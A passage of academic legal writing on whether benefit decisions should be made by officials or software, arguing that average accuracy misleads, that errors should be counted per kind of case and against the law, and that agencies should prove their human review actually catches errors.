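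Pilving and Mikiver gave the usual reply when they rejected accuracy as a reason to skip hearings: average accuracy does not make an individual decision lawful. This is true, but it applies equally to the 4,000 people whose cases officials would get wrong, so it supports a duty to find and correct individual errors, whoever made them. It does not by itself show that an official should decide first, or even review every case.

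Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether officials or software should decide a particular kind of case. A program without the maintenance rule may be right for 98 percent of all claimants and wrong for nearly everyone whose entitlement depends on maintenance. An ordinary official who knows the rule would do much better for those claimants, even if that official makes more arithmetical mistakes in other cases. An authority should therefore compare officials and software separately for each kind of case. It should also count every decision that the law does not permit as an error, not just those that differ from past practice, because a comparison with past practice would have found no errors in the software's decisions at Päraküla.

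Green proposed requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before starting. Given the studies since 2022, a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms looks too strong, but those studies support the demand for evidence. The Colorado teams had their own information and time to talk, which officials in many offices lack. An authority that relies on review should have to show that its reviewers catch errors, and one that wants to drop review should have to show how it will find the people whose cases the system gets wrong.
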